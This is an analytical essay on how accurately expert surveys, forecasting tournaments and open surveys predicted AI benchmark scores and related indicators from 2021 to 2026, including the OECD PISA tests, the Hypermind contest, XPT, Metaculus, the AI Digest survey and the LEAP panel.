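In the OECD's *Putting AI to the test*, GPT-3.5 solved 35% of a set of PISA mathematics tasks in November 2022, and GPT-4 solved 40% in March 2023. Students solve 51% on average. Both models did better than the average student in reading and science. GPT-3.5 solved 73% of the reading questions, according to the OECD's *Artificial intelligence and education and skills*.

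Other figures from within the OECD differ. Schleicher's *ChatGPT and PISA* reports 28% in mathematics for March 2022 and 46% for March 2023, and 65% and 85% in science. In the OECD's small comparison with its expert survey, GPT-3.5 solved 12 of 16 science questions, or 75%. The standard error on 16 questions is about 11 percentage points, so this result is compatible with Schleicher's 65% for March 2022. The two mathematics figures for March 2023 are harder to reconcile without knowing whether the questions and scoring were the same.

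The differences matter for extrapolation. A straight line through 35% and 40%, four months apart, reaches 100% in March 2027, after the experts' target date. A line through Schleicher's figures reaches it in March 2026, before that date. In either case, two points are a poor basis for a trend.

The PISA results also cast some doubt on the experts' ratings of the AI of 2021–22. PISA mathematics and PIAAC numeracy are about equally hard for people: the average student answers 51% of the PISA tasks correctly, and the average adult 57% of the PIAAC questions. The experts' majority put AI at 66% in numeracy, above the average adult, but GPT-4, a newer system than any they had rated, scored below the average student in mathematics. The majority may have rated AI too highly, or the year of preparation that the experts were told to assume might have made up the difference. The tests also differ in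 content, so the comparison can't show which explanation is right.

All these runs are more than three years old, so they don't directly measure the AI of 2026. *PISA-Bench* (2025) is a newer benchmark that adapts PISA questions in mathematics, science and reading for models that process both images and text, with translations into five further languages. Because it keeps questions with figures, it is closer to the mixed formats of PIAAC numeracy than a text-only test would be. But public PISA items may appear in the data on which developers train their models, so a high score could partly reflect memorization.

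Scores on broader exam benchmarks suggest rapid progress. The OECD notes that the largest version of GPT-3 averaged 44% on MMLU, a 2020 collection of 57 tests ranging from elementary to university level. The leading models may since have saturated it.

This evidence suggests that the literacy forecast was close to the truth. A general-purpose model from 2022 already solved nearly three-quarters of PISA's reading questions without special preparation, and the experts were predicting what a prepared system could do four years later. The numeracy forecast is also plausible but less certain, because the direct results started lower and success depends on reading pictures and maps as well as calculating. A strong score in text-based mathematics wouldn't show that a system can count the packaged bottles in a photograph.

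Requiring a score of exactly 100% would be a harsh test of either forecast. A system with a 98% chance of answering each of the 57 literacy questions correctly, independently of the others, would have only about a one-in-three chance of getting them all right. A more useful test is whether the experts did better than a prediction of no change. With starting points of 80% in literacy and 66% in numeracy, their forecast of 100% is closer if the true 2026 scores are above 90% in literacy and 83% in numeracy. In numeracy, it is closer than the extended downward trend if the true score is above 76%. Current systems probably score above these thresholds, but only testing them on the actual questions could confirm it. Those results would also show whether the three sceptics of 2016 were too pessimistic about the hardest numeracy questions, where any score above 70% would be closer to the later forecast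 than to theirs.

### From expert ratings to capability indicators

The OECD moved towards direct tests partly because experts disagreed on numeracy. It also found that experts often didn't know whether AI could do a specific task. In most of its education test surveys, between 39% and 54% of the questions drew uncertain answers from more than a fifth of the experts. The exception was the first numeracy round of the follow-up, at 18%, but experts also disagreed most in that round.

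Because benchmarks don't cover every skill, the OECD decided to combine direct tests with expert judgement. It commissioned experts to develop ways to choose high-quality tests, sort them by the ability they measure and merge the results into single indicators.

The OECD released the resulting AI Capability Indicators in June 2025. They cover nine areas of human ability, including language, problem solving, creativity and social interaction. Each has a five-level scale, with the abilities that are easiest for AI at the bottom and full human equivalence at the top. According to the OECD, 32 experts wrote the chapters of the accompanying technical report and another 25 reviewed them. Instead of guessing whether AI could answer a given question, experts now describe the levels and judge what the published evidence shows.

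The indicators can't show whether the forecasts for 2026 were right. They place AI on broad levels instead of giving the share of PIAAC questions it can answer, and the OECD finalised the first ratings in November 2024, more than a year before 2026 began. The OECD presents the indicators as a beta version and invites researchers to help improve them. Its *From PISA to AI* still lists "a PISA for AI", a systematic set of tests for AI systems, as a future goal. The OECD's *Call for evidence, connections and collaboration opportunities* lists updating the indicators with the latest public evidence as one of the project's two priorities for 2026.

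## Forecasting contests scored against benchmark results

Nobody can grade the OECD's forecasts for 2026 until someone runs the test. Forecasting contests mostly avoid this problem because they ask about benchmarks on which AI developers already publish scores. Contestants predict the score, usually with a range or a probability distribution, and the organisers pay for accuracy. In the contests scored so far, language and mathematics scores mostly rose faster than people expected, though the size of the error varied a lot depending on who made the forecast and when.

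### Four benchmarks on Hypermind

In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning professor at Berkeley, commissioned a contest on Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate probability forecasts. Contestants predicted the best score any AI system would reach on each of four benchmarks by 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. Two of the benchmarks were MMLU and MATH, which consists of problems from high school math contests. The other two were Something-Something v2, a video recognition test, and CIFAR-10 robust accuracy, which measures how often a system correctly classifies small pictures that someone has altered to fool it.

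Each benchmark had a prize pool of USD 5,000, split across the four target dates, with more for later dates. With 60 to 70 participants, the average payout was only about USD 80 per benchmark, or USD 20 per date. Contestants entered probability distributions, and Hypermind typically pays by a proper scoring rule, so they had a reason to enter what they believed.

The best score on MATH was 6.9% when the contest began. The benchmark's creators had found that accuracy rose very slowly with model size, and they thought substantial progress would take new methods, as the newsletter Planned Obsolescence noted in 2023. The contestants' forecast of 52% by 2025 therefore looked bold, and Steinhardt wasn't sure that even the top of his own range would have included 50%.

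| Benchmark and target date | Hypermind forecast from 2021 | Hypermind forecast as of July 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, June 2022 | 12.7% | – | 50.3% |
| MATH, June 2023 | 21% | 64.1% | 69.6% |
| MATH, June 2024 | 31% | – | at least 69.6% |
| MATH, June 2025 | 52% | – | about 97% on a subset |
| MMLU, June 2022 | 57.1% | – | 67.5% |
| MMLU, June 2023 | – | 72.5% | 86.4% |
| Something-Something v2, June 2022 | 73.0% | – | 75.3% |
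| CIFAR-10 robust accuracy, June 2022 | 70.4% | – | 66.6% |

The 2024 result for MATH is a lower bound, because the best score to date can't go down. The 2025 figure comes from MATH-500, a 500-problem subset that developers came to use instead of the full test.

The MATH forecast for 2022 was 38 percentage points too low. Google published the 50.3% score, from its Minerva model, on the day the question closed. Steinhardt later wrote that Minerva had raised the record from 7% to 50%, so if the contest had closed a day earlier, the same forecast would have been about six points too high. The result for a single target date is therefore weak evidence, but the forecasts for the following years missed by even more. The error was 49 points for 2023 and about 45 for 2025, when the score had almost no room left to rise. In log-odds, which adjust for that ceiling, the error grew from 1.9 for 2022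 to 2.2 for 2023 and 3.5 for 2025.

A DeepMind model called Gopher scored 60.0% on MMLU in December 2021. This exceeded the forecast for June 2022 about ten weeks after the contest closed at the end of September.

The 2022 results on MATH and MMLU both fell outside the contestants' 90% ranges. If the ranges had been well calibrated and the four questions independent, the chance of two or more misses would have been about 5%. But the questions weren't independent, since the same kind of language model set the record on both tests.

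### Was it the entry form?

Hypermind's interface limited how wide a distribution contestants could enter on some questions, so their ranges could have been too narrow even if their beliefs were sensible.

Eli Lifland, a forecaster who published his own entries, thought there was about a 40% chance that the limit had put the MMLU result outside his 90% range. For MATH, he hadn't used the full width available. He would have given more weight to high scores if the form had let him combine several distributions, but he was about 90% sure that the actual result of 50.3% would still have been above his 95th percentile.

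Better evidence comes from a separate forecast of the 2026 MATH score, which Steinhardt bought for about USD 2,500 from Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good track record and a particular interest in AI. The group worked in a tool without any such limit. The score reached in 2022 was at about the 75th percentile of their forecast for 2026, so the forecast of a well-paid group with a free choice of distribution was also far too low. The interface and the small prizes probably made the Hypermind results somewhat worse, but they don't explain the miss on MATH.

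The contestants overestimated the score on only one of the four benchmarks in 2022, the robustness test. Steinhardt found this somewhat worrying because it suggested that AI capabilities were improving quickly but reliability only slowly. The evidence for that is thin, since the forecast was less than four points too high, on one benchmark in one year, and the result was inside the 90% range.

### Steinhardt's own forecasts

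After the first results, Steinhardt guessed that most machine learning researchers would have done even worse than the contestants. He couldn't check, because hardly any had written down forecasts. So in July 2022 he registered his own forecasts for June 2023 and explained them in *Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023*. He spent one hour on the exercise with his research group.

For MATH, they listed ways in which someone might improve on Minerva, such as a better method of choosing among many generated answers, and estimated a gain of about 21 points if a large company tried. They also made a second estimate by assuming that progress would slow to 60% of its past pace of 2.9 points a month. Both methods gave about 71%. Steinhardt allowed a 12% chance that nobody would make significant progress, then raised his median to 73%, partly because forecasters on another platform, Metaculus, predicted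 74%. His 80% range was 55% to 90%. For MMLU, his median was 82%.

The results were 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU. In *AI forecasting two years in* (2023), Steinhardt reports that these scores fell at the 41st and 66th percentiles of his forecasts. Both are fairly close to the median, which is a good result, though from only two questions. He judged that the Metaculus crowd had done slightly better.

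The Hypermind crowd did worse, mainly because of MMLU. Steinhardt had pointed out in his July post that the crowd's median forecast of 72.5% was too low, because a model combining the strengths of two existing ones would already score about 74.2%. Hypermind's forecasts closed a month later, and the actual score still fell far outside the crowd's distribution. Some of those forecasts may not have been updated.

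Steinhardt acknowledged that two questions are too few to show that anyone is good at forecasting benchmark results. He also checked whether his reasons had been right, which is rarer than checking the forecasts alone and probably more useful. Most of the improvements he had listed for MATH happened, but he had forgotten that newer models would train on more data as well as being larger, and that a new model can be worse than its predecessor in some respects. He correctly expected larger models to drive progress on MMLU.

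The MATH question also shows how much a result can depend on the rules, since the best score in the summer of 2023 was anywhere from 70% to 84% depending on what they allowed. The team that set the record of 69.6% had a better way of choosing among answers, which scored about ten points higher but relied on training data that the rules excluded. In August 2023, after the question had closed, another paper reported 84.3% from GPT-4 with a tool for running code. Readers of Steinhardt's review disagreed about whether such a score should count, since the contests that the problems come from ban calculators. Steinhardt judged ambiguous cases on a question he was also forecasting, which he admitted was a bit sketchy.

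### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make forecasts more accurate, ran a much larger contest from June to October 2022. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, or XPT, brought together 169 people. About half were superforecasters, generalists chosen for their very accurate records in earlier tournaments, and the others were experts on AI, climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and other risks. (Published accounts differ on which group had 89 members and which had 80.)

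Most contests reward only accuracy, but the XPT was also meant to find out whether people who disagree can persuade each other. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes the procedure. Participants first forecast alone, then joined a group made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. Next, the organisers merged each superforecaster group with an expert group, and the members debated again and revised their forecasts. There were prizes for accuracy on questions about 2024 and 2030, and the institute also rewarded written arguments that made others' forecasts more accurate.

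Many of the questions were about catastrophes over the rest of the century, which nobody can grade for decades. The short-term ones, including benchmark scores, gave the institute something to grade sooner. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what actually happened in AI:

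| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

These percentages are the probabilities that the forecasters had given to the outcomes that occurred. The experts' 21.4% for MATH is neither the score they predicted nor how often they were right. Their median forecast for the 2024 score was 80%. Since the chance of any exact score is tiny, the 21.4% probably covers all scores at least as high as the one reached. If so, the result fell at about the 79th percentile of the experts' forecasts and the 91st percentile of the superforecasters'. Both groups were too low, but the result would still be inside a 90%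 range. The Hypermind contestants of 2021 had done much worse over a shorter horizon.

The XPT participants had an advantage because Minerva's result came out while they were working on their first forecasts. They could have known about the jump that had surprised the other forecasters, but some apparently didn't. In the first round, the superforecasters' 95th percentile for MATH in 2024 was 55%, less than five points above what Minerva had already scored. Steinhardt suggests that some may have run out of time, and that the experts may have looked better only because they had heard the news. The superforecasters gave much higher forecasts in the final round. One participant cited the Hypermind results as a warning not to underestimate progress again.

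Debate may not always have improved the forecasts. Experts initially gave much higher estimates than superforecasters for the cost of the most expensive AI training run in 2030, but after discussion both groups settled on roughly USD 100 million to 180 million. The newsletter Planned Obsolescence called these figures far too low and predicted a run costing over USD 1 billion by 2025. The question doesn't resolve until 2030, but if the newsletter was right, the superforecasters persuaded the experts to abandon a more accurate forecast.

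### Experts against generalists

On the four AI outcomes, the experts assigned about two and a half times as much probability as the superforecasters did to what happened. But the two groups were about equally accurate across all resolved questions. The gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, roughly the distance between a median forecaster and one at the 57th percentile, and it wasn't statistically significant. A comparison sample of educated members of the public was 1.82 standard deviations less accurate than the median participant.

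The experts were ahead of the superforecasters on AI but not overall, partly because they did worse on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost USD 7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was USD 4.50 and the experts' was USD 3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes, while the superforecasters predicted 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million.

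Experts expected faster progress than generalists in both AI and climate technology, which made their forecasts more accurate than the generalists' in AI but less accurate in climate technology. I'd guess that the AI experts did know something the generalists didn't, since the generalists had only a few months to pick up much of the relevant research.

But the results would look much the same if experts tend to be optimistic about technology in their own field and, in AI, that optimism happened to be accurate.

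The institute also compared participants with two mechanical rules, one predicting no change and one extending the current trend. Individual participants did not beat either rule, partly because many questions were about rare events or slow-moving quantities. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, far more than choosing experts over superforecasters or the reverse.

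### Metaculus and the indicators that grew more slowly

Metaculus lets anyone enter a forecast and combines the entries into a single prediction. It has run several AI contests, with many more questions than Hypermind's but usually shorter horizons.

The earliest contest, held with the AI Index, ran from December 2018 to December 2019. Mishra and colleagues report that it collected 2,700 predictions on 100 questions, with an average Brier score of 0.146 on those that had resolved. They call this notably better than the 0.25 an uninformed forecaster would score by answering 50% every time. That baseline is easy to beat. If only one event in five happened, a forecaster who knew only that could answer 20% to every question and score 0.16. Without knowing the share of events that occurred, we can't tell whether 0.146 is a good result or a mediocre one.

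The grantmaker Open Philanthropy later commissioned a larger tournament, with 111 questions about outcomes six months to more than six years ahead. Besides benchmarks, it covered computing power, the number of new research papers, and economic indicators such as the market value of technology companies. By June 2023, 69 of the questions had clear answers, and Open Philanthropy published a review of how well the crowd had predicted them.

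For each question, the reviewer found the percentile of the crowd's forecast at which the result fell. If forecasts are unbiased, these percentiles should spread evenly between 0 and 100. They did over all 69 questions, but because opposite errors cancelled out. Forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated the growth of computing power and the number of papers. They also slightly overestimated the economic indicators, though chance could explain that.

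The reviewer raised the possibility that AI improves surprisingly fast on well-defined tests while its effects elsewhere lag behind, but gave good reasons to doubt it. The computing questions included a ranking of supercomputers that mostly run scientific simulations and have little to do with AI. The number of papers posted in six months may depend on conference deadlines.

ing: the 42 questions without a clear answer by June 2023 presumably included most of those with the longest horizons, so the review says little about forecasts several years ahead.

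The errors on individual benchmark questions were often small. For Metaculus' *What will the state-of-the-art performance on SuperGLUE be on 2021-06-14?* (2020), about a set of language tasks, the crowd predicted 90.5 and the result was 90.4. For COCO, a test of finding objects in pictures, it predicted 58.9 and the result was 63.3. Sometimes the crowd was too high, as with Metaculus' *What will the value of the herein defined Image Classification Performance Index* (2021), where it predicted 124 and the result was 121.13. These errors are all far smaller than the 38-point error on MATH. But the SuperGLUE question closed only four months before its target date, and the other two were about a year ahead at most, on tests where progress had become gradual.

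A forecast that misses by only a few points can still be poor if its range is narrow, as the crowd's ranges were. The review used a log score, which is higher the more probability forecasters placed near the actual result. Forecasters who spread their probability evenly over all the values on offer would score zero. The crowd averaged 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all resolved questions of this type on the site, and scored below zero on about 30% of the questions. An earlier and smaller Metaculus series, in which top forecasters and AI safety experts took part, had averaged 1.77 and showed no bias. The later tournament's prize money evidently didn't guarantee better forecasts, though its questions may have been harder.

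Open Philanthropy found no sign that forecasts about two years ahead were worse than those less than a year ahead, or that questions with more forecasters had more accurate forecasts. Every question had at least 25 forecasters, and adding more beyond that probably helps little.

Metaculus forecasters also predicted scores on Steinhardt's benchmarks after the surprises of 2022. That July, their median forecasts for MATH were 83% in 2024 and 88% in 2025. They were the most accurate of the groups Steinhardt compared for 2023, but systems scored about 97% on MATH-500 in 2025. If that is a fair guide to the full test, their 2025 forecast was about nine points too low.

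### How far the results carry

Scored contests can correct untested impressions. In 2022, Steinhardt believed that AI experts were worse than generalist forecasters at predicting benchmark results. A year later, after seeing the experts' forecasts in the XPT, he concluded that they were better. His earlier view came from informal conversations, and he suspects that people think harder when they have to commit to a number and can win a little money. Experts who volunteer for a tournament may also be better forecasters than those who don't.

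There were far fewer independent tests than questions. Multiplying the superforecasters' probabilities for the four AI outcomes gives about 3 in 100,000, but that assumes progress in mathematics is no evidence of progress in reading. If the four outcomes were as closely linked as the separate probabilities allow, the chance of all four would be 2.3%, the probability of the least likely one. The right figure is somewhere in between, and probably nobody can say where. The superforecasters did badly either way, but they may have made one mistake about language models rather than four separate ones.

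The choice of benchmarks also affects the size of the errors. Organisers like tests that AI still does badly on, since those are the interesting ones. When the record on MATH was 6.9%, a forecast of 12.7% could be at most six points too high, because records don't fall, but up to 87 points too low. A few such questions can make it look as if forecasters underestimated progress across the whole contest.

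Nearly all of the large misses come from the same few years, when language models went from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and beyond. A forecaster who simply added twenty points to every forecast would have seemed very skilled on MATH. However, an analysis of 64 Metaculus questions on AI that had resolved by July 2021 found weak and inconclusive evidence that forecasters had overestimated the pace of progress.

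Inside knowledge is a problem for contests with prizes. One participant in both the Hypermind contest and the XPT wrote that he had skipped the MMLU questions because he knew GPT-4's score many months before the public did. Some readers thought he should have used it, since the point of a contest is an accurate forecast. Others replied that he owed confidentiality to the people who had told him. Contests can't count on forecasts from people who have already seen next year's scores, though they are often the best placed to predict them.

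Success over one or two years is also weak evidence of accuracy over longer horizons. Sempere (2023) argues in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* that even excellent forecasters are an imperfect fit for long-term questions. In the XPT, accuracy on the resolved questions had almost no correlation with forecasters' beliefs about the risks of the coming century, so the scores gave no reason to side with either the worried or the unworried. The questions for 2030 will be a better test. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists, which the experts gave a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%.

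## Expert panels and open surveys since 2024

Most of the contests above surveyed forecasters only once, but two newer projects ask about AI on a regular schedule. The AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress to general readers, runs a yearly survey open to anyone. The Forecasting Research Institute, which also ran the XPT, surveys a panel of invited experts about once a month. The open survey's median forecasts of benchmark scores for 2025 were mostly good. Few of the invited experts' forecasts have come due, but early results suggest the experts were too cautious.

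### The AI Digest survey for 2025

The first edition, described in *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025), drew 421 respondents between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025. Respondents predicted the best score on each of five benchmarks by 31 December 2025, about a year ahead. They could skip any question, and between 345 and 380 people answered each benchmark question.

The respondents selected themselves, after the organisers advertised on Twitter, in a newsletter and through personal contacts. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* (2025) adds that some well-known AI researchers shared their forecasts, so some of their followers may have taken part. Epoch AI, a research organisation that reviewed the results with the organisers, reports that 73% of respondents claimed some professional or academic experience in AI. Of those, 80% had five years or less, so about 15% of all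 respondents had more than five years.

Their expectations were unusual too. Half thought that by 2030 machines would do every cognitive task better and more cheaply than human workers, and 90% expected this by 2040. Three-quarters thought there was more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. Epoch AI calls this combination of views fairly common among people concerned with AI safety. The survey therefore can't show what AI researchers in general expected, though a self-selected group can still forecast well.

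The five benchmarks mostly test skills useful for AI research. RE-Bench has seven open-ended machine learning problems. A score of 0 matches the starting code and a score of 1 matches an engineer's reference solution, but a good system can score above 1. SWE-bench Verified has 500 programming tasks, and Cybench has 40 tasks from hacking competitions. OSWorld tests everyday computer use, such as adding page numbers to a document, and FrontierMath has several hundred very hard math problems.

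The last column of the table gives each forecast's skill relative to a prediction of "no change". A perfect forecast scores 1. Two benchmarks have a second starting score because the organisers updated their materials while the survey was open.

| Benchmark | Score at the start | Median forecast | Result | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 0.94 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55%, then 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 0.73, then 0.23 |
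| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | 0.57 |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 0.74 |
| FrontierMath | 2%, then 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 0.98, then 0.96 |

All five forecasts beat "no change", and two were almost exactly right. Only the SWE-bench Verified forecast was too high.

### Starting scores that moved

How skillful the SWE-bench Verified forecast looks depends heavily on the starting score. Midway through the survey, OpenAI announced o3, with a reported score of 71.7%. Scores rose only nine points from there, and the forecast missed by seven, so its skill was 0.23. Measured in log-odds, its skill was −0.07, slightly worse than predicting no change.

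But Binksmith and colleagues allowed only one attempt at each problem, so they didn't accept the o3 score, for which OpenAI had counted the best of five. Under their rules, the record at the end of December was 62%, which gives a skill of 0.62. This is probably the fairest figure for people who answered late, because the starting score and the result follow the same rule.

The Cybench forecast was too low partly because respondents were given an outdated starting score. The organisers told them that the record was 35%, unaware that a US government institute had already measured 45% with OpenAI's o1. The median respondent expected a gain of 27 points, to 62%. The same gain from 45% would have given a forecast of 72% and halved the error.

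Respondents' written reasons suggest other causes. Many thought AI companies would avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test because such scores would attract scrutiny. Others cited the difficulty of the tasks and did not extrapolate from earlier results.

The combined median forecast for FrontierMath was accurate only because two groups of respondents missed in opposite directions. According to Epoch AI, the median among people who answered before the o3 announcement was around 30 points below the result, and the median among those who answered afterwards was around 10 points above it. That implies forecasts of roughly 10% and 50%, with skills of about 0.2 and 0.4. Crowd forecasts often benefit from errors that cancel out, but here the cancellation depended on how many people answered before and after the announcement. With more early respondents, the combined median would have been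 too low.

Some results are also hard to compare with their starting scores. OpenAI measured the starting 24% on FrontierMath, while Epoch AI measured the final 40.7%. Epoch AI's own best result for o3 was 18.7%. OSWorld's developers changed most of its tasks in July 2025. The RE-Bench result covers only five of the seven problems and comes from Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Nobody had tested Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 on RE-Bench, and either might have scored higher.

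For SWE-bench Verified, many respondents expected the usual rapid climb to saturation at around 90%. Epoch AI doubts that faulty tasks kept scores near 80%, because the models it has run have together solved 87% of the problems. But the forecast of 88% was still ambitious, since it required one model to solve more problems than all of those models combined. AI Futures Project, which helped organise the survey, also predicted too high a score in AI 2027, its scenario of very rapid progress. Its *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* reports that the scenario predicted 85% by mid-2025, while the best actual score was 74.5%.

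### Ranges, rankings and the 2026 edition

Fewer than four in ten respondents also gave an 80% range. Across all five benchmarks, 81% of these ranges contained the result. The figure was about 87% for RE-Bench and SWE-bench Verified, 77% for FrontierMath and 70% for Cybench. It was 86% for OSWorld, but that figure may predate a correction that raised the OSWorld result from 66.3% to 72.6%.

That is almost exactly what well-calibrated forecasters would achieve, but it is based on only five outcomes. All 130 ranges for Cybench were checked against the same result, 82%, so they don't count as 130 separate tests.

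Forecasts of quantities other than benchmark scores were worse. The median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was USD 16 billion, but the actual figure was USD 30.4 billion, which only 58% of the forecast ranges contained. Respondents also expected the share of Americans naming computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem to rise from about 0.45% to 2%, but it rose only to 0.625%. The skill of that forecast was about −7, mostly because the share hardly changed.

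Another question was whether OpenAI would raise its rating of the risk that its models could help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In May 2025, the organisers wrote that they wouldn't be able to resolve it because OpenAI had changed its rating system. The final review still counted it as a yes, based on GPT-5.2. Since the median probability had been 30%, the question then counted as a poor forecast instead of being discarded.

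Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 gave higher benchmark forecasts than those who expected them later, but the two groups were about equally accurate. Those who expected them later were slightly more accurate on average, by a margin that chance could easily explain (p = 0.39). One year of benchmark results therefore can't show which group is right about the longer term. This undercuts the suggestion in AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* that, naively, AI is on track for human-level machines in 2030 because respondents were about right on benchmarks.

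The group invited forecasts for 2026 until 25 January of that year. The new edition again covers benchmark scores, revenues and public opinion. Its forecasts run to the end of 2026, so we can't fully compare them with the results yet.

Ajeya Cotra, who finished third in the first survey (2025), published her own predictions for 2026 on 14 January 2026. About a month later, in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), she wrote that her software engineering forecasts already felt much too conservative.

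### How the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel works

The Forecasting Research Institute started its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP, in June 2025. The first three surveys included 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 AI policy specialists. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, more than half of the computer scientists are professors, and about a quarter of the industry group work for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the US public answer the same questions for comparison.

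The institute drew up lists of prominent people in each field and later expanded them to about 4,000 names. About 280 people on these lists, or 7%, completed at least one survey, and other experts joined on a colleague's recommendation. Because so few took part, their views may differ from those of nonparticipants. In the first wave, 28% of participants had ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct resources to where they do the most good, compared with 14% of those invited. Employees of leading AI labs were underrepresented, making up 8% of participants compared with 18% of those invited.

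The institute corrects for this by giving more weight to underrepresented groups, and it reports that the weighting barely changes the results. But weighting only corrects for traits the institute measured. If the lab employees who had time for a survey expected slower progress than those who didn't, giving their answers more weight wouldn't correct that bias.

Each wave has five or six questions. Only a small share are about benchmarks, and others cover investment, electricity use, jobs and scientific research. Experts receive USD 2,000 for a full year of surveys, and there are prizes for accurate forecasts and for the best written explanations. The institute keeps its criteria for judging the explanations secret so that nobody can tailor their explanations to them.

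When a question asks for a number, panelists give their 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles. The result should fall between the 25th and 75th percentiles half of the time. This range is much narrower than the 80% and 90% ranges in the other surveys, and readers can learn little from it about how likely panelists think extreme results are. Two experts could give the same three numbers even if one thinks a near-perfect score is possible and the other rules it out.

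The institute also combines the experts' answers into a single distribution, which includes both each person's uncertainty and the disagreement between them:

total variance = average of the experts' own variances + variance of their means

If one expert expected a score of 40% and another expected 60%, each with a standard deviation of 10 points, the average of their own variances and the variance of their means would both be 100. Individual uncertainty and disagreement between the experts would then each account for half of the total variance. The panel's actual split across all suitable questions was nearly the same, with 49% from uncertainty and 51% from disagreement. Calculating this split requires assumptions about the shape of each expert's distribution, because three percentiles don't determine it.

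The institute's main charts show the spread of experts' medians, which covers only about half of the panel's full uncertainty.

### The panel's benchmark forecasts

The table lists the median forecasts for three benchmarks. METR, the research organisation behind RE-Bench, maintains the third, which measures the length of software tasks that an AI model can complete 80% of the time. A task's length is the time it would take a human expert.

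| Question | Asked in | Score at the time | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, 2030 | mid-2025 | – | 75% | – | 50% |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), 2026 | late 2025 | about 7% | 14% | – | – |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), 2030 | late 2025 | about 7% | 33% | – | – |
| METR task length, end of 2026 | spring 2026 | 1.5 hours | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours |

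Individual forecasts varied widely around the group medians. On FrontierMath, 23% of experts gave a median forecast of at least 90% for 2030, a score the institute counts as saturation. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of difficult programming problems, the quarter of superforecasters with the highest forecasts expected a score of at least 60% by 2030, almost twice the experts' median.

LiveCodeBench Pro provided the first clear check. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 scored 33% after the survey closed on 20 December 2025. This was more than twice the experts' forecast for 2026 and equal to their forecast for 2030. The score is for the problem set from the third quarter of 2025, and later sets may be harder because the benchmark changes its problems regularly. However, the institute says the final result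 can no longer be lower than 33%. The experts' forecast for 2026 therefore has a skill of at most 0.28.

A reader of the institute's post pointed out that the set has only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five of them. The four best models before it had each solved one, and together they had solved three different ones. The experts' forecast of 14% amounts to about two problems. A model with a true success rate of 20% would solve five or more out of 15 about 16% of the time, so luck could explain part of the jump. This makes the result weaker evidence about AI's programming ability. The forecast was still too low, because the question was about the highest score, whether or not luck contributed to it.

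The institute concluded that its median expert was substantially underestimating progress, as forecasters had in the XPT.

The task-length forecasts probably have the same problem. The survey opened on 20 April 2026, when the record was an hour and a half. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the model's result as 3 hours and 6 minutes. This exceeded the public's forecast and covered 84% of the rise that experts expected by the end of December. Unless progress nearly stops, the experts' median will also be too low.

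The FrontierMath forecast is for the end of 2030. By the end of 2025, months after the survey, the best score was already 40.7%.

In the first three waves, superforecasters expected slightly less progress than experts overall. On task length, their forecast was slightly higher than the experts', by six minutes. Superforecasters had made larger errors on AI in the XPT, so they had more reason to revise their views. The higher forecast fits that explanation, but the gap is far too small to prove it.

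### A predicted share reported as a probability

In its first wave, LEAP described three scenarios for AI at the end of 2030: slow, moderate and rapid progress. It asked experts what percentage of its panelists would, at that time, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened. Their average answer was 23% for rapid progress and 28% for slow. The institute reported these figures as the chances that the experts gave each scenario.

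Critics on an online forum objected that a predicted share of panelists is not a probability. Suppose an expert sees a 30% chance of rapid progress. She expects 90% of the panel to choose that scenario if it happens and 10% to choose it if it doesn't. Her prediction for the share then has a mean of 34% and a median of 10%, and neither matches her 30% probability. One critic wrote that the institute scores this question by squared error, which makes 34% her best answer. Few panelists are likely to have worked this out during the survey, and at least one superforecaster said publicly that he had misread the question.

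The institute's researchers defended the design. People may still disagree in 2030 about whether progress was rapid, but anyone can count the panel's votes, which lets the institute reward accurate forecasts. One of them also argued that the criticism didn't affect the results much, because several pieces of evidence supported each of the report's five main findings. But they accepted the criticism of the wording and rewrote the passage to say that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario.

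The new wording is accurate, but readers still can't tell from it what the panelists meant. If some gave a predicted share and others their own probability, the 23% mixes the two. Asking for both numbers would have avoided this but made the survey longer.

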